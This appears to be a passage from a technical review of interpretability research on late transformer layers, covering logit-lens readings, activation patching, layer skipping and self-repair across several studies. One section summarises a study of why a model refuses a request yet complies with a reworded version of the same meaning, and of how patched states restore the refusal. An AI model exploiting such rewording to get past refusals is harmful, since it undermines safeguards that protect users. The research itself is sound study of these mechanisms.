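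Whether the late layers make the answer worse here depends on which answer counts as right, since the intact model's "errors" follow the pattern in its prompt. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with A and B in one task, early exits did no better than guessing. So the middle layers seem to rely on the labels' ordinary meaning, while the late heads add the meaning given by the examples.

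### A forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", that have an obvious one-word answer, and told the model not to use that word. With greedy decoding, the model still produced the forbidden word on 624 of them. In sampled answers, it broke the rule 5% of the time when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and 44% of the time when that probability was at least 0.8.

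The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Up to layer 21, the lens gives the word almost no probability in any condition. On prompts with the most obvious answers, the word's final probability without the instruction is about 0.93, whether or not the model later obeys. With the instruction, it is 0.86 when the model fails to obey and 0.22 when it obeys. When the model obeys, the probability rises until about layer 25 and then falls.

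Rana also estimated how much each component adds to the word's logit. In layer 27, the feed-forward part adds 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracts 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. These figures are also readouts, and they cover only one token. A component that adds the same amount to every candidate's logit doesn't change the choice, so the figures don't show how much the margin between candidates moved.

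The interventions used 125 failures and 125 successes. Rana ran each prompt with and without the instruction, then replaced the final-position state of the instructed run with the state from the uninstructed run, one layer at a time. The table shows how much this state patch changed the word's probability.

| Outcome | Patch after layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
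|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | Under 0.01 either way | Up 0.01 to 0.03 | Up 0.01 to 0.06 | Up 0.02 to 0.07 | Up 0.24 to 0.38 |
| Failures | Under 0.01 either way | Down 0.01 at most | Down 0.05 to 0.14 | Down 0.14 to 0.15 | Down 0.11 to 0.14 |

A patch after layer 27, the last layer, necessarily produces a rise equal to the average suppression in the successes, which is 0.38. A patch after layer 25 gives the last two layers a state from a run without the instruction, yet the word regains at most 0.07. Layers 26 and 27 can still read the instruction from earlier positions, and they restore more than 80% of the suppression.

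The last two layers can turn the model away from its preferred word. This doesn't prove that they do so alone in an ordinary run, because earlier layers may already have done part of the work. Rana also patched each layer's attention output alone, which changed the probability by at most 0.10. This is consistent with the first result because the other layers can still read the instruction.

In failures, the patch lowers the word's probability, which Rana takes as a sign that the instruction had primed the word. The sample overstates this priming because it gives equal weight to prompts with weak and strong natural answers, although 438 of the 624 failures come from the group with the strongest. In that group, the instruction still lowers the word's probability by an average of 0.19 in failures, compared with 0.90 in successes. The instruction raised the probability in 27% of all failures.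 In most of the others, the late layers suppressed the word too weakly or hardly at all.

An earlier version of the paper contained several errors, including a patching procedure that could let one patch affect the next. Rana reran all the experiments for the corrected version. The corrected version still covers only one model, and it reports changes in probability rather than how many answers a patch flipped.

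### A preference that starts out wrong

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, claims that models often prefer the wrong answer in their middle layers and that late layers then rescue it. The main test uses 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in something that reverses the answer, such as a "not". For each pair, Deng computes

D(l) = m_a(l) − m_b(l),

where m_a(l) and m_b(l) are the lens margins of the same token over the same rival on the two prompts after layer l.

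Suppose one prompt says that a valve is open, the other says that it is not open, and the margin is how strongly the model favors "open" over "closed". If the final margins are 3 and −1, then D, the first minus the second, is 4. If the margins in a middle layer are 1 and 2, D is −1 there, so the model favors "open" more strongly after "not open" than after "open". Taking the difference removes any constant preference for "open". When D has the wrong sign, the model must be wrong on at least one of the prompts at that depth, but it may be right on the other.

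Deng defines the "wrong-dip" as the furthest move to the wrong side between 25% and 90% of the model's depth. The lens can badly overstate it. In Llama-3-8B, the lens measured a dip of 0.72, while an intervention measured 0.023.

A middle-layer state can produce the wrong token when it is copied into a neutral prompt and the remaining layers are run from there. In that setup the later layers have no access to the original question, as they do in the original run, so the test doesn't show that the model would have answered wrongly without a late correction.

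To test the correction itself, Deng scaled down what the last 15% of the layers add, in steps, to zero. On the main pairs, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell only from 98% to 95%. The answers that did change were mostly in the third of the items with the largest dips:

| Model and task | Flips, largest dips | Flips, smallest dips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, main pairs | 11.0% | 0% |
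| Qwen2.5 7B, who did what to whom | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 8B | 6.7% | 0% |

Part of this link may follow from how the test is set up. Scaling the last layers to zero is an early exit, so it gives the lens reading at 85% of the depth. The size of the dip in similar tests suggests that Deng measured it with the lens in this test. If so, an item that is wrong at 85% of the depth both has a dip and flips when the last layers are removed.

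Compressing the late layers avoids this problem because they still run. Deng replaced the feed-forward weights in these layers with simpler approximations in two sizes of Qwen2.5. Items with large dips were three to seven times as likely to flip as items with small ones. Deng found no such link when compressing the middle layers in the same way or when storing all the weights less precisely.

This supports late correction, but other results make the evidence less clear. In larger models, removing part of the middle layers' feed-forward units also affected items with large dips most. Compressing the middle layers had the same effect on the who-did-what-to-whom task. A large dip may therefore mark items that are fragile in general, not just those that late layers correct. But the final margin predicted which answers changed with less precise weights and the dip didn't, so a large dip isn't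 merely a sign of a small margin.

The correction also tends to happen earlier than "late" suggests. Deng records the last depth at which D has the wrong sign. This depth averages, for example, 0.34 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and 0.55–0.59 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. By this measure, the preference is usually right soon after the middle of the network, which is consistent with the small loss of accuracy when the last 15% of the layers are missing.

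Training can enlarge or shrink the dip with little change in the answers. Instruction tuning increased the dip measured by intervention in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters, but reduced it in Llama-3-8B. Deng also fine-tuned two Qwen models with a penalty on wrong margins in layers between 30% and 85% of the depth. This cut the dip by 67–70%, and the models still answered at least 99.6% of the held-out items correctly, so they don't need to pass through the wrong answer first.

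### Going back to a correct state

Chen, Guo and colleagues (*From Brewing into Resolution*, 2026) looked for the opposite case, in which a model reaches the right answer and then loses it. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 24,300 short Python programs whose result is a single digit, and tested the state at the final position after each layer in two ways. They used a simple classifier to predict the digit from the state, and they copied the state into a prompt without the code to see whether the model's remaining layers could produce the digit.

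The first jointly correct layer is the first one at which both tests give the right digit. On 6,240 programs (26%), the model reached such a layer but still answered wrongly. These programs account for almost half of its wrong answers. In some of them, the right digit may have appeared by chance, since a reading that keeps changing among ten digits has many layers at which it could match the right one. When the researchers required three correct layers in a row, a quarter of the programs with a jointly correct layer no longer qualified.

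For the bypass test, they took programs with a wrong final answer and saved the state h(l) at the first jointly correct layer l. They then ran the model on the same prompt and, k layers later, replaced the state with the blend

0.7·h(l+k) + 0.3·h(l).

The rest of the model ran as usual. They used 50 programs for each type of task, or slightly fewer where l+k went past the last layer. As a control, they applied the same blend to 25 programs per type that the model had answered correctly.

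| Task | Recovered, k = 2 | Recovered, k = 4 | Recovered, k = 6 | Controls still right, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a value | 67.3% | 41.3% | 35.1% | 96.0% |
| Arithmetic | 39.6% | 29.2% | 22.2% | 60.0% |
| Conditionals | 52.2% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 92.0% |
| Function calls | 36.7% | 36.2% | 20.0% | 70.8% |
| Loops | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.2% | 68.0% |
| Unrolled loops | 44.9% | 32.7% | 34.1% | 76.0% |

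Averaged over the tasks, 47.8% of the wrong answers became right at k = 2, about 35% at k = 4 and 26% at k = 6.

If we write h(l+k) as h(l) + Δ, where Δ is everything the k layers in between have added, the blend equals h(l) + 0.7·Δ. Reinserting the earlier state at this strength is therefore the same as reducing what those layers add at the final position by 30%.

Reinserting the earlier state in full, which is the same as skipping the k layers at that position, recovered only 10.4% on average, about as many as random digits would get right. If those layers had only spoiled a finished answer, skipping them should have restored it. Chen and colleagues attribute the low recovery to the difference between the earlier state and the kind of state later layers normally receive. Rescaling the earlier state to the length of the later one raised recovery to 31.5%. The skipped layers may therefore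 make necessary changes to the state as well as push it toward the wrong digit.

The control answers were all correct before blending, so they could only get worse, and on average 23% became wrong. This shows that blending isn't harmless, but not how often a similar disturbance would correct a wrong answer by chance. Some wrong answers also became right in the compressed models that Dutta and colleagues tested. Blending in the state from an unrelated program would have been a better control.

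A narrower intervention had much smaller effects. For 82 programs, the researchers used the lens to find the layer where the wrong digit overtakes the right one and stays ahead. They then removed only the part of that layer's attention output that favors the wrong digit over the right one. This corrected 13.4% of the answers, and doing the same in all later layers as well corrected 15.9%. Removing a random direction corrected none. So attention in these layers contributes to some of the errors, but most remain when this part of its output is removed.

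They also compared loops with equivalent programs written out step by step. The model had answered 70 of the written-out programs wrongly. Replacing the feed-forward outputs of layers 25 and 26 with those from the matching loop corrected 13 of the 70. This contribution patch shows that what two late layers add can decide an answer. As a control, the researchers inserted an unrelated program's output, which changed no answers. This control is weak because they tested it only at layer 26, where even the matching loop's output changed just one answer.

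### Reasoning models and an agent

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, intervened on models that write out their reasoning. They took the direction d that the output matrix associates with the answer token and changed the state h at one layer to

h − α(h·d)d.

They did this at four depths between 50% and 97% of the way through the model, using 60 questions per task for each 7-billion-parameter model and 20 for each 32-billion-parameter model. The share of answers that switched between right and wrong reached 23% for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and 38% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles. It reached 55% (11 of 20 questions) for the 32-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek model on the same puzzles. The effect was clearly largest in late layers.

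The researchers describe this as removing the answer direction, which is accurate only for α = 1. They also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported the strength with the largest effect on the answer's probability. At α = 5, a component of size 2 along the direction becomes −8, so the intervention pushes the state strongly away from the answer. Close to the output, this lowers the answer's logit almost directly, whatever the late layers normally do. It also broke some outputs. One puzzle answer became endless repetitions of "ump", a fragment of the puzzle's made-up answer word. The 55% therefore shows that a strong push on the late state can prevent the right answer, but not that the late layers choose it.

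*The Lever Is Late* (2026), an unreviewed study on Zenodo, applies similar methods to a coding agent's decision to finish its task. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, has 64 layers. A classifier could detect around layer 23 whether the agent had completed the task, but the decision to finish appeared in the lens only in layers 51–63. The researchers then copied late-layer states from successful runs into 12 runs on matching tasks in which the agent had kept working and never finished. The agent finished in 5 of the 12 with this patch, 3 with an average state from successful runs, and none without a patch. Interventions on middle layers failed, which is the more interesting result because late-layer patches tend to work on any task. However, twelve cases from one model are too few to support a general conclusion.

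### What late changes may have in common

The six studies tested different things, so the table lists the most relevant intervention for each task.

| Task | Intervention | Effect | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with false examples | Zero five attention heads in GPT-J | Closes 38.9% of the accuracy gap | Whether newer models do the same |
| Avoiding a forbidden word | Patch in the state from a run without the instruction | Last two layers restore over 80% of the suppression | How many answers depend on those layers |
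| Negation and similar pairs | Compress late layers | Items with large dips flip 3–7 times as often | Whether these items are simply fragile |
| Short programs | Reduce what two layers add by 30% | 47.8% of selected wrong answers become right | How many would change by chance |
| Planning puzzles | Push against the answer direction | Up to 55% change correctness | Whether α = 1 has any such effect |
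| An agent's decision to finish | Patch in a late state | 5 of 12 cases finish | Almost everything, with 12 cases |

In the first three tasks, a familiar answer competes with the one that fits the prompt. The late heads in GPT-J push the output toward the labels in the prompt, and the last layers of Qwen2.5 push it toward the answer that follows the instruction. When a model names a capital, the familiar answer is also the right one, so there is no competing answer for later layers to override. This may be why late layers matter more in some tasks than in others.

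The model seems to lose correct answers late on the short programs, even though they contain no obvious conflict of this kind. A conflict in the prompt also doesn't guarantee a late change. The "so" and "yet" sentences described earlier have one word that reverses the answer, but patching the last token starts to flip Llama's choice at about the middle of the network. By Deng's measure, the preference on negation pairs also turns near the middle.

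The choice of model could explain some of the pattern. Rana's study and the one by Chen and colleagues both used 28-layer versions of Qwen2.5, and both found the main changes in layers 22–27. In Rana's readings, the lens showed almost nothing before layer 22, so the wrong digit may seem to overtake the right one there partly because the lens only begins to work at that point. In Llama-3-8B, Deng found almost no dip when using interventions, and compressing the late layers changed few answers.

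The Hard Decision Layer and the transition point don't rule out late changes, since both are averages over many questions. If 95% of the answers are stable after some layer, the average looks settled, even if the 5% that still change all come from one kind of prompt.

None of the six studies removes the same late layers on matched prompts with and without a conflict and counts how many answers change, although Rana's prompts would suit this test well. One could skip layers 26 and 27 with the instruction present and again with it absent, and record the margin between the forbidden word and its strongest rival. If these layers only refine an answer that is already settled, the model should still avoid the word on the prompts where it had obeyed. If they suppress the word, it should return on many of those prompts, while the answers without the instruction should stay mostly the same.

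## From one token to a whole generated answer

Nearly all the tests so far stop after a single token. When a model skips layers while generating a whole answer, each changed token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so one different word can lead to a different conclusion. Skipping also alters the stored internal values that later tokens depend on, even where the words stay the same.

### What a skipped layer leaves in the cache

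In each layer, attention uses vectors called keys to select the relevant earlier positions and vectors called values to bring in information from them. The layer computes both from the residual stream that enters it. The states at earlier positions don't change as the text grows, so programs compute the keys and values once for each position and layer and cache them.

If the program skips layer 20 at one position, that layer stores no keys or values in this cache for that position, so they are missing if layer 20 runs at a later position. The layers above it still store keys and values, but compute them from a residual stream without layer 20's contribution. The experimenter can supply the missing keys and values by computing them anyway and discarding the rest of layer 20's output, or by running the position again in full afterwards. If the program skips layer 20 at every position from the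 start of the prompt, neither fix is needed because nothing reads that layer's part of the cache.

According to Glavas and colleagues, errors build up during generation because the model relies on wrong earlier tokens and because approximations fill the missing cache entries. Reducing one source of error can increase the other. In their comparison on OPT-1.3B, early exit gave the least accurate final state but, on average, the most accurate intermediate states, from which the cache is computed. Exiting after layer 12 leaves layers 1 to 12 unchanged, so all the error is in the layers above them. Skipping evenly spaced layers spreads the error over the network, which gives a better next token but less accurate caches.

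With 12 or 16 of the 24 layers running, skipping layers at even intervals matched early exit on the intermediate states and was much closer on the final one. These results come from one small 2022 model and one instruction dataset, so they are mainly of historical interest.

### At which positions to skip

The positions at which an experimenter skips the layers determine what a changed answer can mean.

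| Positions with skipped layers | Cache of the prompt | Possible reasons for a changed token |
|---|---|---|
| Answer position only | Intact | The layers' work on this token |
| All generated positions | Intact | That, or changes in earlier generated tokens or their cache entries |
| Prompt and generated positions | Altered | Any of these, or a different reading of the question |

With the middle option, the skip has to begin at the last position of the prompt, because the model predicts the first generated token there. If the program runs the whole prompt through every layer, as in the set-up of Glavas and colleagues, the first generated token always matches the intact model's. On multiple-choice questions answered with one letter, the flip rate would then be zero whatever the skipped layers do.

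### The same text, then a free run

Five runs of each prompt with greedy decoding can separate these effects:

1. Let the intact model write its answer, and save the tokens, the logit margins and the cache.
2. Run the model on that same text, skipping the layers at one position at a time, with the intact cache for all earlier positions. The share of positions where the top token stays the same shows how much the skipped computation matters for the current token.
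3. Run it on the same text again, now skipping the layers at every position that predicts a generated token, so that each one reads cache entries from skipped passes. Any further loss of agreement comes from the cache.
4. Let the model write its own answer with the layers skipped. Record where the first different token occurs, what the final answer is, and how long the text becomes.
5. Let the model write its answer with the skipping program but with no layers skipped, to find out how many tokens change for technical reasons.

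Researchers call the method of steps 2 and 3 teacher forcing. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, measure agreement this way because in free generation a single altered prediction changes everything after it. If the model with skipped layers inserts one extra word, a position-by-position comparison matches each later word with the word that follows it in the original answer, and agreement falls to almost zero even if the rest of the sentence is identical.

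Step 5 is necessary because adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results in low-precision arithmetic, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. Jin and colleagues report that this changes 0.25–0.33% of tokens during ordinary decoding, so a skip that changes 0.2% of tokens is hard to distinguish from the effect of rounding.

### How small disagreements add up

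If each token agrees with probability p, independently of the others, all n tokens of an answer agree with probability pⁿ. At 99% agreement per token, all 100 tokens of an answer match with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and half of answers contain a mismatch by token 69. At 99.9% per token, about 90% of 100-token answers match completely, and at 95%, fewer than 1% do. Rounding alone, if it changes 0.3% of tokens, would change at least one token in about a quarter of 100-token answers.

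Real mismatches aren't independent, because they cluster at tokens where the intact model is unsure. In one of the set-ups that Jin and colleagues tested, overall agreement was 98.4%. It was 100.0% for the 68% of tokens where the full model's top probability was at least 0.95, and 82.7% for the 6% where it was below 0.5. This uncertain group accounts for about two thirds of the disagreement (17.3% of 6% is about 1 percentage point out of 1.6), although Jin and colleagues say that the disagreement is confined to it. Most of the rest must come from tokens with top probabilities between 0.5 and 0.95.

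Clustering can raise or lower the 37% rate of complete matches. If every 100-token answer has 94 safe tokens and 6 uncertain ones, each with a one-in-six chance of changing, the average agreement is still 99%, but only 33% of answers match completely. If half of the answers always match, and each token in the others has a 98% chance of matching, the average is still 99%, but 57% of answers match completely. Experimenters should therefore count complete matches directly instead of calculating them from the average.

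A changed token may not change the final answer. The model may write "so" instead of "therefore" and still reach the same number. Step 4 therefore records the final answer separately from the first mismatch.

### Cached context in place of skipped computation

The results of Jin and colleagues show how much an intact cache can help when a token skips most of the computation. They studied looped models, which send each token through the same stack of layers several times. Ouro-2.6B, for example, makes four passes through its 48 layers. With early exit, the current token and all the context go through only the first passes. With late entry, a new token goes through only the last passes, but the cache for earlier tokens comes from all four.

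Without training, sending a token directly into the fourth pass gave 75.1% agreement with the full model, compared with 94.9% for stopping after the first pass. The fourth pass normally receives vectors with a length of 37 to 51, whereas the median length of a raw token vector is 0.76. Applying a fixed linear conversion to the token vector, without changing the model's weights, raised agreement to 91.9%. Most of the lost agreement therefore came from giving the fourth pass an input in the wrong form, not from skipping the earlier passes. The same could be true when skipping a layer ruins an ordinary model's output.

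After a short fine-tuning that accustomed the later passes to raw tokens, agreement on the fixed text of GSM8K answers was as follows:

| Passes for the current token | Passes behind the cache | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First two | Two | 95.4% |
| Last one | Four | 96.2% |
| Last two | Four | 98.4% |
| Last three | Four | 99.2% |

One pass with a full-depth cache did better than two passes with a shallow one. In free generation with two passes per token, the model solved 74.9% of the GSM8K problems with the shallow cache and 85.3% with the full one, close to the full model's roughly 87%. A 3-point difference in agreement per token had become a 10-point difference in correct answers. If each token matched independently, only about 20% of 100-token answers would match the full model's completely, even at 98.4% agreement per token, so many of the correct solutions probably differ from the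 full model's in wording.

The fine-tuning may have favoured late entry, so the researchers also trained a version for early exit on the same data for the same number of steps. This raised early exit's one-pass agreement from 89.8% to 92.5%, still below late entry's 96.2%.

Results also depend heavily on how the experimenter fills gaps in the cache. When Jin and colleagues combined keys from the first pass with values from the fourth, the model did not agree with its full version at any position. With keys from the fourth pass and values from the first, agreement was 29.6%. A skipping experiment that mixes cache entries this way could ruin the answer even if the skipped layer hardly matters.

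An ordinary model can benefit from an intact cache too. If an experimenter skips layer 20 only at the answer position, the layers above it still read keys and values from earlier positions, which contain what layer 20 added there. The answer may survive because the model had already used layer 20 on the earlier tokens. Skipping the layer at those positions as well would show whether this is the case. The effect can't be assumed to be the same size as in looped models, because they use the same weights in every pass and needed training for late entry. In the ordinary models that Csordás and colleagues tested, layers in the second half had little effect on later positions, so the problem should be greater for earlier layers.

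### Longer and less confident answers

Skipping layers may also change where a model stops writing. In *LiteStage*, Kang, Song and Kim (2025) tested TinyLlama-1.1B, fine-tuned to answer questions in three stages: recall relevant facts, analyse the options, and summarise. They treated the attention and feed-forward parts of its 22 layers as 44 separate sub-layers and skipped those that changed the direction of the residual stream least.

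On science questions, skipping 10, 15 or 20 sub-layers in the recall stage lowered the model's confidence in its tokens and made its output longer. Both effects were clearest with 20. Ten sub-layers take about as much computation as five whole layers. In the intact model, confidence partly recovered later in the output, but with sub-layers skipped it kept falling. Part of that fall may come from averaging, because the average at a late step includes only the outputs that haven't ended yet, and confidence in these may have been low from the start.

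The answers probably get longer because the model also has to predict when to stop. The text ends when a special end token gets the highest score, and if skipping reduces that token's margin, the model continues. The additional tokens can use up the time saved. On CommonsenseQA, skipping four sub-layers in the slowest stage was fastest, and beyond five, further skipping made the whole answer slower. *LiteStage* therefore stops the model once its average confidence over the last five tokens falls below 0.5. Anyone who uses the shortened texts to study layers would have to apply the same rule to the intact model.

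The effect of skipping also differed by stage. When Kang and colleagues skipped sub-layers in all three stages, accuracy fell sharply after about ten were skipped. It fell almost the same way when they skipped sub-layers only in the summary stage, but much more skipping was possible in the recall stage before accuracy suffered. The summary stage was this sensitive even though its tokens varied least and so might have seemed the easiest to predict. Average agreement over a whole answer can therefore be high even when the few tokens that state the conclusion change.

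### Agreement counts from draft-and-verify decoding

Draft-and-verify decoding, a method for faster generation, produces many comparisons between a full model and a version of it with skipped layers. The reduced version drafts a few tokens. The full model then processes them all in one pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one, and predicts its own token at each position. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement and puts its own token there before the next draft begins.

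With greedy decoding, a token is accepted only when both versions choose it after the same text. The full model's choice replaces each rejected token, so the counts resemble teacher forcing more than free generation.

Amer, Das and Kurdahi (2026), in *ConfLayers*, tested the method on two Llama 2 and two Llama 3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The drafting version skipped 41–50% of the layers, and the full model accepted 86.0–99.4% of the drafted tokens, depending on the model and task. For Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, it accepted 98.3% with 41% of the layers skipped. These figures seem hard to reconcile with those of Lad and colleagues, who removed only one layer from small models and found that the token changed at perhaps 5–28% of positions.

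Besides model size, the choice of text may explain some of the difference. Lad and colleagues used human writing, while here the model predicts its own greedy output, which tends to be more predictable.

The acceptance rate can also be lower or higher than the share of tokens on which the two versions agree. Amer and colleagues divide the accepted tokens by all drafted tokens, including those after the first disagreement, which the full model discards even if they would have matched. If the two versions agree on 95% of tokens and each draft has five tokens, the expected number accepted is 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵, or 4.3, so the acceptance rate is 86%. But *ConfLayers* takes the model's confidence into account when drafting. If a draft ends as soon as the reduced version becomes unsure, the hardest tokens aren't counted, and the acceptance rate overstates agreement.

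When the model samples its tokens at random instead of taking the top one, acceptance means something else again. *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* gives the usual rule, which accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, P_full / P_draft),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the full and the reduced version assign to it. Suppose the reduced version gives token A a probability of 0.5, and the full model gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. A drafted A then has an 80% chance of acceptance, although the full model ranks B first. Only acceptance counts from greedy decoding can be read as counts of unchanged top tokens.

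### Why the chosen layers make agreement look high

These counts are biased mainly because a search picks the skipped layers for being removable, as in other methods for faster generation. *ConfLayers* keeps the set of skipped layers that yields the most accepted tokens, and in an example with Llama 2 13B, it excludes the first and last layers from skipping.

One search on GSM8K problems shows how much the choice matters. An early set averaged 1.42 accepted tokens per draft, and a set found a few rounds later averaged 9.13. In the main results, the average for the same model and task was 3.39. The 3.39 includes drafts from before the search ended, but the 9.13 was probably also partly luck, because each round scores a set on a limited number of drafts and the search keeps the highest score.

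The selected sets can also be useful for other tasks, however. When Amer and colleagues used the set found on news summaries for translation from German, the acceptance rate was 97.6%, compared with 95.4% for the set found on translation itself. Testing a set on new material removes the advantage of having been chosen on the same text, but not the bias toward removable layers. Experimenters could learn about late layers in general by fixing the layer group in advance and comparing it with random groups of the same size.

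The *rigor-matched audit* of *ConfLayers* and SWIFT, another draft-and-verify method, reports accuracy and running time on two small Qwen2.5 models but no counts of matching tokens. It also describes *ConfLayers* as an early exit whose tokens the full model never checks, which is not the method Amer and colleagues describe. The poor GSM8K result for *ConfLayers* with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (7.7% correct, against 41.3% for ordinary decoding) is therefore weak evidence about the published method.

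The audit calls SWIFT lossless, meaning that verification should leave the distribution of outputs unchanged. But on GSM8K, SWIFT solved 30.7% of the problems with the larger model, compared with 41.3% for ordinary decoding, and 30.3% with the smaller model, compared with 18.0%. The ranges over the three runs don't overlap for either model. Something besides verified skipping, perhaps in the settings or the scoring, must have differed between the methods. Researchers should check that the verified text is what the intact model writes before they treat acceptance counts as agreement with that model.

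An older study by Glavas and colleagues is a more extreme example of selection. For each prompt, they generated answers with 4, 8, 12 and all 24 layers of OPT-1.3B, then chose among them by word overlap with a reference answer. The chosen answers matched the full model's average score using an average of only 5.6 layers per prompt. Even with no limit on computation, they chose a reduced model's answer for more than 68% of the prompts. With four attempts, a worse model will often have the highest score by chance, so the result doesn't show that most answers need only a few layers.

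### From the first token to the outcome

Patching experiments have the same gap between one token and a whole answer. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) studied why a model refuses some requests but complies with reworded ones that have the same meaning. They patched states from the refused prompt into the reworded one in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which has 64 layers. In a depth sweep, they replaced the states at the last two positions of the prompt and measured how much of the difference in first-token logits the patch removed. They used 13 pairs of prompts, and another 14 as an extension.

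| Layer | Median gap closed, 13 cases | First tokens switched | Median gap closed, 14 cases | First tokens switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 3% at most | 0 | 1% at most | 0 |
| 37 | 40% | 4 | 32% | 5 |
| 48 | 60% | 8 | 61% | 9 |
| 52 | 88% | 12 | 84% | 13 |
| 64 | 100% | 13 | 100% | 14 |

The result in the last row is guaranteed, as it is in every sweep at the final position. The effect barely changes from layer 51 to 60, so layer 52 isn't special. The rise from layer 37 to 51 is more informative.

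Xu and colleagues also let the model write complete answers after a patch at layer 52, and it refused again in 12 of the 13 cases. This patch covered the last 21 positions of the prompt, while the one that switched 12 first tokens covered only the last two, so the matching counts are misleading. The paper doesn't report complete answers for the narrower patch. The true rates are also quite uncertain, since there were only 13 cases and they were selected because the model had treated the two prompts differently.

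The number of positions patched can affect the result. In seven other cases, the researchers tried the reverse, turning a refusal into an answer. Patching only the last position at layer 52 worked in four cases, and patching the last 22 positions worked in all seven. The cache likely explains the difference. A wide patch changes the keys and values that the layers above store for all those positions, and every generated token can attend to them. After a narrow patch, most of the original entries remain and can pull the output back toward a refusal.

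The extension began with 16 cases, but the researchers left two out of the sweep because both prompts in each case led to the same first token. If the two prompts still led to different outcomes, as in the other cases, the model's refusal can't have depended on the first token alone, and a test of that token would have shown no difference.

### Choices made earlier in the text

A test at the final position can also miss a choice the model made at an earlier position. As Jacopin recounts, Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects candidate rhyme words at the line break, before it writes the line that will end in one of them. Attention can later retrieve such a choice from the cache. If an experimenter skips some layers only at the end of the line, the cache entries from the line break stay intact, so the rhyme may survive even if those layers were needed to choose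 it.

Jacopin looked for the same behaviour in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem for Gemma, he suppressed the internal features for the natural rhyme with "about" and inserted a feature for "around", at one position at a time. The probability of "around" rose to 0.457 when he did this at the last position of the prompt, and stayed near 0.00000005 at every other position. The paper's first version presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. A July 2026 correction points out that the effective position is just the final prompt token, and that the line break has no causal effect in these two models. The rhyme experiments therefore don't show the models choosing a rhyme at an earlier position.

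The evidence from factual recall is more relevant, because patches at the sentence's subject did change later predictions there. Jacopin measured how attention responded to these patches in Llama. One head in the last layer stood out in 48.6% of the cases, more than twice as often as any other, and it usually attended less to the subject after the patch. This suggests that the head carries information from the subject to the final position. But the change in attention is only a response to the patch, and removing the head would better test whether the answer depends on it.

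His skipping experiment on couplets shows another complication of free generation. Skipping layers 5 to 9, for instance, raised the number of rhymes from 2 to 7 out of 10. But the layers were missing while the model wrote the line, so the words before the rhyme could change too, and a different line may call for a different ending. One could instead keep the intact model's line as fixed text up to its last word. One run would then skip the layers only at the line break, another would skip them only at the position before the last word, and the rhyme word's margin could be compared.

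## Why an answer can survive although the removed layer mattered

Removing a layer can make it look less important than it is if later layers compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. It can also make the layer look more important than it is if the removal puts the model in an unnatural internal state.

### Direct and total effects

A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the margin when the outputs of later layers are held at their values from the intact run. Its total effect is how much the margin falls when the layer is removed and the later layers run on the changed input. In the four-layer toy model, layer 1 has a direct effect of 0, because it writes only to h, but a total effect of 6. Layer 3 has a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of 6. When later layers compensate for the missing layer, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect.

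Suppose A leads B by 1.5, and one layer has a direct effect of 2. If we remove the layer and freeze everything after it, the margin falls to −0.5 and B wins. If the later layers respond and restore 1.5, the total effect is only 0.5. The margin is then 1, and A still wins. At least two different mechanisms can produce these numbers:

| Contribution to the margin | Backup | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
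| All other layers | −0.5 | 1 |
| Layer under test | 2 | 2 |
| Later layer, intact run | 0 | −1.5 |
| Margin, intact run | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Margin without the tested layer, later layer frozen | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Later layer after the removal | 1.5 | 0 |
| Margin without the tested layer | 1 | 1 |

In the backup case, the tested layer decides the answer in the intact run, and the later layer does so only when the tested layer is removed. In the suppression case, the later layer always cancels most of what the tested layer adds, and A would win without either of them. A skipping test gives the same result for both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to check what the later layer contributes in the intact run.

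### Removing the attention part of a layer

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of effect on prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They used 1,209 prompts and a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, so the exact numbers are dated. At the final position, they replaced one layer's attention output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. To measure the direct effect, they applied the output matrix to the attention output alone, keeping the final normalisation at its value from the intact run.

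They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. When they replaced the attention output of layer 18, for instance, attention in layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention parts hardly changed. Some late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. These changes are signs of both mechanisms in the table.

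At middle depths, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of its variance. The 92% measures how closely the compensation followed the loss, not how much of the loss it restored. Nearly all of the response to removing layer 23's attention came from the feed-forward parts.

Attention parts very near the top had only direct effects because few later layers remained to respond. Self-repair is therefore a bigger problem in tests of middle layers than in tests of the last few.

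The 70% can't be used to calculate how often the leading token changes, because McGrath and colleagues measured that token's logit relative to the average across all tokens. They didn't compare it with the highest logit among the other tokens, which may also change.

They also found that self-repair doesn't require dropout, since this model was trained without it. Dropout may still increase redundancy, as Lad and colleagues suspected for GPT-2.

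### Removing single heads

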